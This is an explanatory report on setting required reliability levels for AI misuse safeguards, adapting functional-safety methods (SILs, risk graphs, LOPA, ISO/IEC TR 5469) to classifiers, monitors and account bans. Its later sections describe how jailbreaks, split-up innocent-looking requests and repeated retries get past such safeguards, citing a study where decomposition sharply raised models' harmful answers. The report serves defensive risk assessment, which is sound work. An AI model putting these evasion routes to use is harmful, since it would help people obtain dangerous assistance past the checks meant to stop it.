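# Required reliability levels for AI safeguards against adversarial users

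## What a required reliability level is

A required reliability level is a limit, set in advance, on how often a protective device may fail to do its job. Engineers have used such limits for decades in chemical plants, railways and factory machinery. This field is called functional safety, and its central standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now use protective devices too. One kind is the classifier, a program that labels text as allowed or forbidden. A company might rely on a classifier to block requests for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. The classifier will miss some of these requests, and a required reliability level would limit how often that may happen.

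Whether a classifier's error rate is acceptable depends on how often harmful requests arrive, how much damage a miss could do, and how much harm people are prepared to accept. Missing one harmful request in a hundred might be acceptable if one came every fifty years, but not if ten came every day. Functional safety has names for these quantities and a way of calculating with them, but the people who devised it mostly had in mind parts such as valves and relays, which don't face adversaries.

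### Demands and harmful events

The task that a protective device performs is its protective function. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that should open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, to keep the vessel from rupturing. A separate requirement sets how reliably the function must work, and in IEC's example it must make rupture 150 times rarer.

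A demand is an occasion when the function must act to prevent harm. For the valve, a demand occurs when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. For the classifier, a demand occurs when someone asks for help with the weapon, but not when someone asks for a recipe or help with homework. The demand rate is the number of demands per unit of time. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function fails to act when a demand occurs.

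The tolerable frequency is the highest rate of harmful events that those responsible accept, and engineering cannot determine it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in American aviation. Developers of the most capable AI systems apply their own thresholds, but these mostly concern what a model can do rather than how often harm may occur.

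The basic relation is a multiplication:

harmful events per year = demands per year × PFD

If every missed demand causes harm, the highest probability of failure on demand (PFD) that the function may have is the tolerable frequency of harmful events divided by the demand rate. As an invented example, the weapon classifier might receive 500 requests a year, with a tolerable frequency of one harmful event a century. With a PFD of 1%, five requests get through every year. With 0.1%, one gets through every two years. To reach one a century, the PFD must be 0.01 ÷ 500, or 0.00002, which is one miss in 50,000 demands.

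The condition about missed demands is strong, because many people who got an answer would lack the materials, the skill or the real intention to use it, and the answer might be wrong. The relation therefore gives an upper limit on the harm from these requests, and a forecast would need more information. The number of demands also depends on how a demand is defined. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that one demand on a language model may be a single prompt and its response, or a whole task that runs over several turns. Someone who sends forty requests to piece together one procedure has made forty demands under the first definition and one under the second. Either definition works, as long as the demand rate and the PFD use the same one.

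### The four levels

IEC 61508 sorts requirements into four bands, the safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. It has one scale for functions that face a demand at most once a year and another for those that face demands more often or continuously. The bands below are from Rausand's lecture slides, *Reliability of Safety Systems*. A dangerous failure is one that can leave the protective system unable to act.

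| Level | PFD (at most one demand a year) | Risk reduction factor (1 ÷ PFD) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives examples from the Copenhagen Metro, where the interlocking that prevents conflicting train movements is a SIL 4 function and door management is SIL 3. An IEC overview gives a less demanding example, in which a hazard kills one person about every ten years when nothing guards against it. A function with a risk reduction factor of 80 lengthens that interval to about 800 years. A factor of 80 belongs to SIL 1, but the overview at one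 point lists it under SIL 2. This inconsistency lends some support to Redmill's complaint in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that none of the standards explains the concept satisfactorily and that people often misunderstand it.

It is easy to choose the wrong scale for an AI safeguard. According to Rausand, the PFD scale applies only if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof tests, which are periodic tests that reveal hidden faults. The PFD and hourly scales agree at one demand a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a PFD of 10⁻⁴ at that demand rate means 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and both figures mark the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. Above one demand a year, the scales diverge. The weapon classifier, with its 500 yearly demands, needed a PFD of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would be SIL 4 on the PFD scale. The standard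 would put it on the hourly scale, where one harmful event a century is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or SIL 1. The classifier must catch all but one request in 50,000 under either label, so the PFD is more informative than the SIL for a safeguard that faces many demands.

### Required and achieved reliability

Engineers derive the required level from the risk, using a decision tree called a risk graph or a calculation called layer-of-protection analysis. They can do this before anyone has built the device. The achieved level is a property of the finished device. Engineers need both levels to see, for example, that a shutdown system that achieves only SIL 1 is inadequate for a plant that requires SIL 3.

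Records of past failures supply the second figure for a relay, but mostly not for software. Carrone (2016), writing about particle accelerators in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, holds that nobody can show that a software-based system meets the hourly rates. The levels instead set how rigorous the development process must be. SIL 1 requires sound ordinary engineering with documentation and independent assessment, and each higher level adds to that. Following the process raises confidence in the software but does not prove that it meets the rate. *Software SILs*, in the SCSC Newsletter, a bulletin for safety engineers, is more critical. It finds no technical basis for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rate that a SIL implies, and it describes claiming the rate on the grounds that the techniques were used as an abuse of the standard.

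Machine learning removes some of that fallback too. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that the techniques software engineers use to build confidence, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not carry over to machine-learning models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) has since presented a method that computes exactly whether all of a specified region of harmful content lies above a classifier's blocking threshold. The result applies only to that region and does not show how many real requests fall inside it.

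It is hard to tell from published scores how far current systems are from the required levels. Target accuracies for AI models are typically 80 to 99%, and *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* compares this range with the railway hazard rates and finds it far short. The warning seems right, but the comparison is imprecise because accuracy is measured over all inputs and PFD only over demands. If 500 requests in a million are harmful, a classifier that lets everything through is 99.95% accurate but has a PFD of 1, because it misses every harmful request.

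### Random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 divides all failures into two classes. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and occurs at an unpredictable time. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a mailing-list post that reproduces the standard's definitions, says it just means "that your kit breaks". A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacture or the operating procedures. Only a change to the design or procedure removes it, so replacing a part with an identical one doesn't remove it. The failure recurs whenever its cause does, so engineers can reproduce it deliberately by recreating the cause.

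The standard example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which Carrone describes in detail. Software reused from the earlier Ariane 4 tried to fit a number into a format too small for it, and the guidance computer shut down. Its backup ran the same software on the same data and shut down for the same reason within a tenth of a second. The rocket broke up about 39 seconds into the flight sequence, although no component had worn out. In a British study of 34 less dramatic incidents with control systems, which IEC cites, more than 60% of the failures were also present before the system entered service, and faulty specification alone accounted for 44%.

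A classifier's misses are systematic. According to *ProbGuard* (2026), most existing guardrails, as developers often call such classifiers, map a given text to a fixed label. So a harmful text that a classifier has passed once will pass again, for anyone who sends it, until the developer changes the classifier, whereas a worn valve that sticks on one demand in a hundred will probably open on the next.

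This creates a difficulty for the whole idea of a PFD. One of the notes that Ladkin quotes states that systematic failures "cannot be accurately statistically quantified", because no one can easily predict the events that lead to them. And if the answer to each text is fixed, in what sense does the classifier have a 1% chance of failing? The usual reply is that the chance lies in which demand comes next. Zhao writes it as a sum over all possible demands x:

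PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demands that take the form x, and F(x) is 1 if the safeguard fails on x and 0 if it acts. Suppose that 98% of harmful requests take forms that the classifier always catches and 2% take forms that it always misses. The PFD is then 2%. If the share it misses rises to 20%, the PFD also rises to 20%, even though the classifier has not changed. A PFD therefore describes a safeguard together with a population of demands, and is incomplete without that population.

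*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the same calculation to aircraft. In its example, a neural network must spot no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. An average flight passes two such signs, so the network's target is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. The calculation works fairly well here, partly because the pilots remain the main protection and the signs do not change in response to what the network misses, whereas people who want forbidden help can search for forms of a request that get through. Zhao cautions that reliability claims do not replace a separate argument about security.

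Sources disagree about whether these systems are deterministic. Pai says that a trained model is deterministic once it has stopped learning, while Khlaaf describes machine-learning models as non-deterministic. They may be referring to different things. A chatbot usually picks its words partly by chance, so it can refuse a request on one attempt and help with the same request on the next. F(x) in the formula then becomes a fraction between 0 and 1. The failure still counts as systematic under the standard, which classes every failure as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure.

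### AI safeguards and how they fail

A safeguard for an AI system is any measure that stops or detects harmful use. In refusal training, for example, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. This safeguard fails when the model helps with such a request anyway.

Classifiers are separate from the model. An input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers, and it fails when it rates a harmful request as harmless. An output classifier reads what the model has written, and it fails when a harmful answer scores below the threshold and reaches the user. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes an output classifier that sorts outputs into risk levels, which the surrounding system then uses to steer what the model generates. A harmful request that gets past the input classifier but draws a useless answer counts as a failure of the input classifier, but not as a demand on the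 output classifier.

A monitor looks for signs of misuse, often across many conversations, and raises an alarm. It can fail because it raises no alarm, because the alarm comes after the user has what they wanted, or because nobody acts on it. Rausand's list of protective layers in a plant includes alarms only "with defined operator response", and it seems sensible to apply the same rule to monitors. An account ban shuts out a person the company has already caught. The demand on the ban is that person's next attempt to get access, and the ban fails if they succeed.

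A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In IEC 61508's terms, it triggers a systematic failure, and people can copy it because it is only text. A red team is a group asked to try to defeat safeguards so that the developer can find and measure their weaknesses. Khlaaf objects to how AI developers use the term. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, while in AI the term has mostly meant probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model. Such probing reveals little about monitors or bans, which exist for detection and response.

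A false refusal is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. Plant engineers call the equivalent a spurious trip, and Rausand counts avoiding it as one of the two main functions of a protective system. The PFD does not include false refusals, so a company could bring the PFD of its weapon classifier to zero by blocking every request. A required PFD therefore means little without a limit on false refusals. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that the conflict between the two can be unavoidable. When a model can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one only if an algorithm exists that decides whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The proof covers only perfect guards and gives no error rates,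 so it does not show how many legitimate chemistry requests a classifier with one miss in 50,000 would have to block.

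## How functional safety assigns a level

Engineers use a risk graph to find a SIL, and layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to find the highest PFD that a function may have. Both methods are covered in IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Part 3 of that standard, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), gives a framework for finding the level but doesn't specify the level for any particular application. The result depends on the ratings and figures that the engineer supplies.

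### The risk graph

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) lists the four typical inputs to a risk graph with their usual letters. Consequence (C) is how bad the harm would be. Exposure (F) is how often and for how long people are in the danger zone. Avoidability (P) is whether they could get out of the way once something starts to go wrong. W is how often the unwanted event would happen without the function under assessment. A vessel with a good relief valve hardly ever bursts, so a team that rated W from that record would wrongly conclude that the vessel doesn't need the valve.

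The ratings below belong to an invented graph, with round numbers so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Input | Rating | Figure behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | C1: one death | tolerable once in 10,000 years |
| | C2: about ten deaths | tolerable once in 100,000 years |
| Exposure | F1: people present up to a tenth of the time | 0.1 |
| | F2: people present more than that | 1 |
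| Avoidability | P1: at least nine in ten would escape | 0.1 |
| | P2: fewer would escape | 1 |
| Unwanted event | W1: up to once in 100 years | 0.01 a year |
| | W2: up to once in 10 years | 0.1 a year |
| | W3: up to once a year | 1 a year |

For example, if a pressure vessel beside a walkway burst while someone was passing, it would kill that person, so the consequence is C1. Workers are on the walkway for less than a tenth of the day, which gives F1. A vessel bursts without warning, which gives P2. Without a relief valve, the pressure would reach the bursting point about once in fifteen years, which gives W2. The path C1, F1, P2, W2 leads to SIL 2.

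The designer of the graph has already done the arithmetic for the team. At the top of each band, the vessel would burst 0.1 times a year, someone would be there a tenth of the time, and nobody would escape. That makes 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. The tolerable rate is one death in 10,000 years, so the valve must make deaths 100 times rarer. This calls for a SIL 2 function, which reduces risk by a factor of at least 100. Each step in this graph changes the risk by a factor of ten and the required level by one. The valve would need SIL 3 if someone worked beside the vessel all day, or SIL 1 if the vessel gave people enough warning to escape.

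A risk graph is calibrated when its designer has done this exercise with real figures. Omron's *What factors should I take into account when planning to use a risk graph method*, a help page that reproduces IEC guidance, requires the designer of a calibrated graph to express every input in numbers and start from an explicit target for the remaining risk. Every path through the graph should then leave a risk at or below that target. A graph that uses ratings such as "rare" and "frequent" with no numbers behind them can still be useful, but its designer must show that it leads to the same solutions as authoritative good practice.

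Omron adds that the designer should state the range of applications for which the graph holds. The invented graph has no rating for an accident that kills a thousand people, so it is unsuitable for a dam. Its W ratings also go no higher than once a year. People who want forbidden help from a chatbot may try many times a day, so an AI company using a graph like this one would find no W rating that fits at the last step. The company could add higher bands, but each factor of ten in W adds a level, and there are only four levels.

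Even within its range, a risk graph is coarse. *An Improved Risk Graph Approach for Determination of Safety Integrity Levels (SILs)* points out that F combines how often people enter the danger zone with how long they could be exposed there. P depends on five factors, including the operators' skill, how fast the danger develops and the escape routes, but the analyst has only two values to choose from. The definitions of those values tend to describe extremes, with no place for a case in the middle. On the invented graph, an event that happens once in nine years gets a stricter level than one that happens once in eleven, although no one could use plant records to tell these rates apart. Some designers shift the borders between bands so that a common estimate such as "once in ten years" falls well inside a band.

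Primatech, a consultancy, says in *Use of Risk Matrices and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* that some companies prefer risk graphs because they are simple, but that only LOPA or other more quantitative methods can overcome their difficulties. Simplicity matters most on a large site, where engineers may have many functions to assess. *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL Determination* (2014) examines whether it makes the risk graph more efficient in that situation. An AI company may have only a handful of severe harms to consider, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on power grids, so it can do a separate calculation for each. It would also struggle to assign the graph's ratings, because it is unclear what exposure means for a weapon that someone could use anywhere.

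### The automotive scheme

Car makers use a method related to the risk graph. Their standard, ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles and defines four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D (the strictest). A fifth label, QM for "quality management", marks hazards for which ordinary quality control is enough.

The analyst assumes a part has malfunctioned and then rates three things. Severity is how badly people could be hurt. Exposure is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. Complete loss of the brakes gets the worst rating on all three, which makes it ASIL D. Each step down on any one rating lowers the result by one level. Loss of the rear brakes alone is ASIL C, brake lights are typically ASIL B, and tail lights are typically ASIL A.

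Severity and controllability correspond roughly to C and P in the risk graph. Nothing corresponds to W, because the analyst assumes the malfunction occurs and doesn't estimate its frequency. An ASIL therefore rates qualitatively how dangerous a malfunction would be, and ISO 26262 provides no conversion between ASILs and SILs.

The absence of W might be attractive for AI safeguards, since nobody knows exactly how many malicious requests to expect, but controllability presupposes a person at the controls who wants to avoid the accident. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon wants the harm to happen, and the likely victims have no part in the conversation. Controllability would therefore get its worst rating every time and would not distinguish one hazard from another. ISO (2024) has since published PAS 8800 on applying ISO 26262 to AI in road vehicles, but there the driver still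 wants to avoid an accident.

### Layer-of-protection analysis

LOPA replaces the ratings with estimated figures. The analyst begins with the initiating events, which are the things that can start an accident, and estimates how often each occurs. The next step is to list the protective layers that stand between those events and the harm, with a PFD for each. In the simplest case, which Jahanian sets out for a single initiating event, the frequency of the harmful event is a product:

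harmful events per year = initiating events per year × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

If the result is higher than the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another layer or a better one. The size of the gap determines the PFD that this layer must achieve.

In an invented example, a chemical reactor can overheat and explode. The cooling water fails three times a year and the stirrer stops twice a year, so there are five initiating events a year. An alarm sounds each time, and the operators correct the problem nine times out of ten, so the alarm and their response together form a layer with a PFD of 0.1. The remaining 0.5 events a year are demands on an automatic shutdown. The company tolerates one explosion in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. The shutdown can therefore have a PFD of at most 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, or one failure in 500 demands, which falls within SIL 2.

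If the company in this example also fitted a relief vent with a PFD of 0.01, the reactor would explode 0.005 times a year even without the shutdown system. The shutdown system could then fail on one demand in five and still be acceptable, which is a looser requirement than even SIL 1. Engineers use LOPA in this way to decide whether a better shutdown system or an extra vent is cheaper.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis when dependencies are too strong to ignore, because it can represent a shared cause, such as a power cut that both stops the cooling pump and silences the alarm.

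Jahanian's main concern is that standard LOPA deals with functions that prevent an event, whereas some functions only reduce the damage afterwards. In a road tunnel, for example, sprinklers, smoke extraction and evacuation all begin after a fire has started, and several of them may rely on the same equipment. Jahanian's case study has ten pieces of equipment, each of which either works or doesn't, so the tunnel can be in 1,024 different states when the fire breaks out. The method assigns a severity to each state, adds up how often each severity would occur, and compares the totals with what is tolerable. If they are too high, the analyst lowers the PFDs. A similar method could suit a monitor that flags a conversation an hour after the user has got an answer, because the flag may still lead to an intervention before anyone is hurt.

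### The same tolerance with a thousand attempts a year

If a classifier receives 1,000 malicious attempts a year and must meet the reactor's tolerance of 0.001 harmful events a year, its required PFD is 0.001 ÷ 1,000 = 0.000001, or one miss in a million attempts. The strictest band in the PFD table, SIL 4, ends at one in 100,000, so this requirement is ten times stricter than anything in the table. Risk graphs in the style of IEC 61508 use a special mark for such results to show that a single protective system is not enough.

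With 1,000 demands a year, however, the standard requires the hourly table. A tolerance of 0.001 a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 2 in that table. The reactor's shutdown and the classifier would therefore both be SIL 2, although the classifier has to be 2,000 times less likely to miss a demand.

The label is misleading because failures per hour is a sensible measure only for equipment that breaks as time passes. The electronics that limit a machine's speed have some chance of breaking in the next hour, and that chance hardly depends on how often the operator presses the pedal. A classifier has no hourly failure rate of its own. Its failures per hour are the malicious attempts per hour multiplied by its PFD, so they change with the traffic. The table below keeps the tolerance at 0.001 a year and varies the number of attempts. The last column shows which label a classifier that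 misses one malicious request in 10,000 would get.

| Malicious attempts a year | PFD required | Label of the requirement | Label earned by a classifier with a PFD of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | SIL 2 | none |
| 100,000 | 0.00000001 | SIL 2 | none |

Every row requires SIL 2, but the PFD needed to meet it varies by a factor of 10,000. The classifier drops from SIL 2 to no level as the number of attempts rises, even though its code doesn't change. If a supplier sold it as "SIL 2", the claim would hold only up to about 87 malicious attempts a year. For an AI company to be able to check a requirement, the requirement would have to state both the PFD and the number of attempts assumed.

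The figure of one miss in a million also assumes that every miss leads to harm. LOPA lets the analyst multiply in further factors, much as the risk graph does with F and P. If only one successful attempt in 1,000 led to an attack, the PFD could be 1,000 times higher, at 0.001. Nobody has measured that fraction, whereas the reactor's operators can at least count how often the cooling water fails.

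### What a level demands of software

IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, sets out how rigorous software development must be at each level. It is largely tables of techniques for specifying requirements, designing the architecture, choosing the programming language, testing, and making later changes, which it recommends more strongly at higher levels. Khlaaf calls this approach "Production Excellence" and notes that developers also certify software against DO-178C, the equivalent standard for aircraft.

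Under ISO 26262, colleagues may check the design of an ASIL A function in a fairly informal walkthrough, while higher levels call for formal inspections. The most expensive step is from ASIL B to C. Developers of an ASIL B function can describe the design in ordinary language. At ASIL C and D, the standard highly recommends modelling languages with a more precise meaning, and developers must also run the design as a prototype or simulation.

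None of this involves counting failures, so a company can claim SIL 3 for its software before the software has handled a real demand. This makes sense because careful specification and review can find mistakes before they kill anyone, while a failure expected once in 10,000 demands may take a very long time to appear.

So the wrong label has practical consequences. If a company read its classifier's requirement as SIL 2, it would apply the practices that are adequate under IEC 61508 for a shutdown system permitted one failure in 500 demands. If it read the requirement as "beyond SIL 4", it would find no list of practices. Either way, it would still have to ask whether such practices are effective for a classifier that learned its behaviour from examples.

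### Khlaaf's approach to AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf accepts that engineers should give each safety function a target SIL, but does not give one to an AI system. The paper dates from March 2023 and discusses GPT-3 and its contemporaries, although it became widely available on a preprint server in June 2026.

Besides the objection that software techniques carry over poorly to learned models, Khlaaf argues that the tolerable risk of a particular harm is hard to determine, because large models fail in new and unpredictable ways that nobody can quantify as engineers quantify the failures of control equipment. This argument seems to conflate two questions. People can decide how many deaths a century they would accept without knowing how often a model fails, but they need failure rates to tell whether the model meets that limit.

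Khlaaf proposes starting from an operational design domain instead of a SIL. The term comes from self-driving cars and means the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. A general-purpose model would therefore need a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would go through five categories (the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem arises, legally protected characteristics such as race, and the assets at stake) and look for hazards in their combinations.

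Each hazard then gets a hazard risk index, which combines a severity from 1 to 4 with a frequency from A to E. Khlaaf takes the index from an American military standard, MIL-STD-882E. In one of the paper's examples, a program that detects skin cancer may miss tumours in patients with darker skin because it was trained on too few images of such skin. This hazard gets the index 2B, which means its severity is critical and its frequency is probable. The assessors introduce measures against it and rate it again until no undesirable risk remains.

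The index is good for deciding which hazard to tackle first, but it doesn't specify how many tumours, or how many weapon requests, the system may miss. Khlaaf says that determining the likelihoods is beyond the scope of the paper and needs techniques that do not yet exist. The idea of a design domain is more useful for setting a PFD because it helps to specify the population of demands. However, users of a public chatbot aren't confined to its design domain. Anyone can type a question about nerve agents into a cookery assistant, so the company has to include such questions among the demands, even though it never intended the assistant to handle them.

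### What the standards say about AI

The main international document on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards do not currently deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements. Nemko, a testing and certification company, lists the lack of a quantitative mapping from AI to SILs among the report's limitations.

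Its central proposal is a classification with two axes. The usage level describes what the AI does:

- At level A1, AI is part of the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically.
- At level A2, it is part of that system but makes no automatic decisions, as with a diagnostic tool.
- Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that developers use only while they build the system, with the same distinction about automatic decisions.
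- At level C, it is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly, for example by changing the demand rate.
- At level D, it is kept so separate that it has no effect on the safety function.

The other axis is the technology class. Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing standards. For Class II, existing standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For Class III, no one knows a suitable set of methods. The classes apply to components, so a single product may contain more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

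By analogy, a classifier that blocks requests on its own would be at level A1, the most demanding. It would belong in Class II if testing and monitoring can make up for the missing guarantees, and in Class III if they can't, which is disputed. A developer could try to avoid this dispute by arguing that the classifier is only at level C. TR 5469 allows this for AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. Other measures, such as controls on the materials for a weapon, would then have to keep the risk tolerable, and the classifier would only reduce the number of people who reach those measures.

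At every level from A1 to C, the scheme also permits only models that learn before deployment. A classifier that kept learning from live traffic would be outside the scheme unless it were at level D. Companies can still retrain a classifier offline when they discover new jailbreaks, but TR 5469 applies the usual rules for modifying safety software, under which developers analyse the impact of each change and verify the changed module again. A company would find it hard to complete a full revalidation and still block a new jailbreak within hours.

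ISO and IEC are now preparing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* records show that a first attempt at a single document ended in May 2024, when the committee deleted the project. The work continues in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards body, describes part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508 rather than replace it. Part 2 is guidance and part 3 consists of examples, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. BSI says the project is needed because existing standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt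 the technology.

### Whether the requirements transfer to learned classifiers

The best argument for applying functional safety levels to AI safeguards is that the hazard determines the required level. TR 5469 states that the level of functional safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. If society tolerates one mass poisoning in 1,000 years, that limit is the same whether a neural network or human moderators check the requests. A company that declines to derive a figure still accepts some frequency of harm without recording it. IEC 61508 also calls for engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and malicious requests to a public chatbot are foreseeable.

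TR 5469 also reviews the software techniques in the tables of IEC 61508-3 and finds that some apply to AI components, including black-box testing, fault detection, the analysis of changes and probabilistic testing. In probabilistic testing, developers define a target probability and a test set, then measure against the target. Chatbots have an advantage over many machines because they can enter a safe state with little disruption. When its software is in doubt, a chatbot can decline to answer, at the risk of a false refusal, whereas an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

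The first objection is that a learned model lacks a precise specification. For ordinary safety software, developers write down what the program must do and check the code against it line by line. For a learned model, training examples take the place of that document, which leaves a reviewer little to compare the model with. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians, where it is difficult to define every case in advance, such as a person in a wheelchair. The requirement "block help with weapons" is at least as vague, since the chemistry used in weapons also appears in textbooks. Coding standards still apply to the libraries the model runs on, but TR 5469 describes them as very difficult to apply to the model itself, and formal verification as hardly possible for a whole AI system.

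Learned models also make it hard to keep protective measures separate. In ordinary software, engineers try to design each measure so that they can test it on its own. If a developer trains a classifier on new examples to stop one kind of harmful request, its answers to other kinds may change, and the developer can't isolate the effect of the new examples. A classifier that met its target for chemical weapons might therefore miss it after an update aimed at hacking requests.

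These objections undermine the development practices more than the arithmetic. A company can still use LOPA to derive a target PFD for its classifier, but it has to measure whether the classifier meets it. TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence of this kind, with the caveat that it gives no hard upper limit on the error rate. Developers get a confidence interval for the maximum error on a given distribution of inputs, and it holds only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system meets in use. That may be a reasonable assumption for a camera on a factory floor, but the relevant inputs to a weapon classifier come from people who are looking for whatever the tests left out. TR 5469 discusses manipulated inputs and some defences, but it expressly excludes how to control malevolent action arising from a security threat. The guidance planned for TS 22440 is due to cover only general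 considerations on how security threats affect safety.

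## What changes when attackers make the demands

Engineers who use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimate the demand rate separately from the PFDs. This works for a chemical reactor because the cooling water fails just as often however reliable the shutdown system is. People who want forbidden help from a chatbot react to its safeguards. After a refusal, they try again, look for requests that get through and tell others what worked. Some give up or switch to another model. Their behaviour affects both the demand rate and the PFD, so an engineer can't estimate one while treating the other as fixed.

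### What counts as one demand

A demand could be a single request, a conversation, all the activity on one account, or a person's whole attempt to cause harm. Suppose ten people try to get help with a weapon from the same chatbot in one month. They use 20 accounts, hold 200 conversations and send 2,000 harmful requests. The classifier misses 20 of those requests, which are spread across 12 conversations on 8 accounts belonging to 5 people.

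| Unit of demand | Demands | Demands with at least one miss | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Conversation | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Account | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Whole attempt | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The company could truthfully report a PFD of 1% or of 50% for the same month. The tolerable frequency is measured in attacks, and the whole attempt is the unit closest to an attack. The PFD per attempt also depends on what counts as a failure. If the weapon requires answers to five separate problems and only one of the ten people got all five, the PFD per attempt is 10%.

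The request is an especially poor unit for counting demands when no single request looks harmful. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. This person had asked ChatGPT about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb. Counting harmful requests may therefore give no demands, while counting attempts to cause harm gives one, which the safeguards failed if the answers helped. Requests made for fraud can also look harmless. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, June 2025) describes accounts that used OpenAI's models to prepare material for deceptive job applications, and a request for a cover letter looks much the same from a fraudster as from anyone else.

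Brown and colleagues assembled 50 harmful multiple-choice biology questions that weak models got wrong and that two safety-trained Claude models refused. Asked outright, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly. When the researchers split each question into up to twelve innocent-looking requests, it answered 50.6% correctly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure rose from 3% to 46%. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and answering an exam question is much easier than making a weapon. Even so, a PFD of about 1% for open requests is a poor measure of the harm someone could do by splitting up their requests.

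A safeguard does better when it assesses several requests together. Brown and colleagues scored detectors by the probability that they rank a harmful item above a harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf classifier that assessed the innocent-looking requests one at a time scored 0.60, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it assessed each user's most suspicious requests together, although a smaller model gained only 0.03. Attackers who adapted to this detector could still increase its false alarms considerably.

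Judging users also assumes that the company knows which requests come from the same person. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned to OpenAI's models after an earlier ban. Counting by account would record the returning operation as a new one. The company needs a PFD per attempt, but it can count only requests and accounts, so it has to assume which of them belong together.

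### Retries

A PFD of 0.1% per request sounds strict, but a person can send many requests. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

chance of a success in n tries = 1 − (1 − PFD)ⁿ

With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% after 693 tries and reaches 95% after about 3,000. To hold it to 1% over 1,000 tries, the company would need a PFD of about 0.001%, a hundred times stricter.

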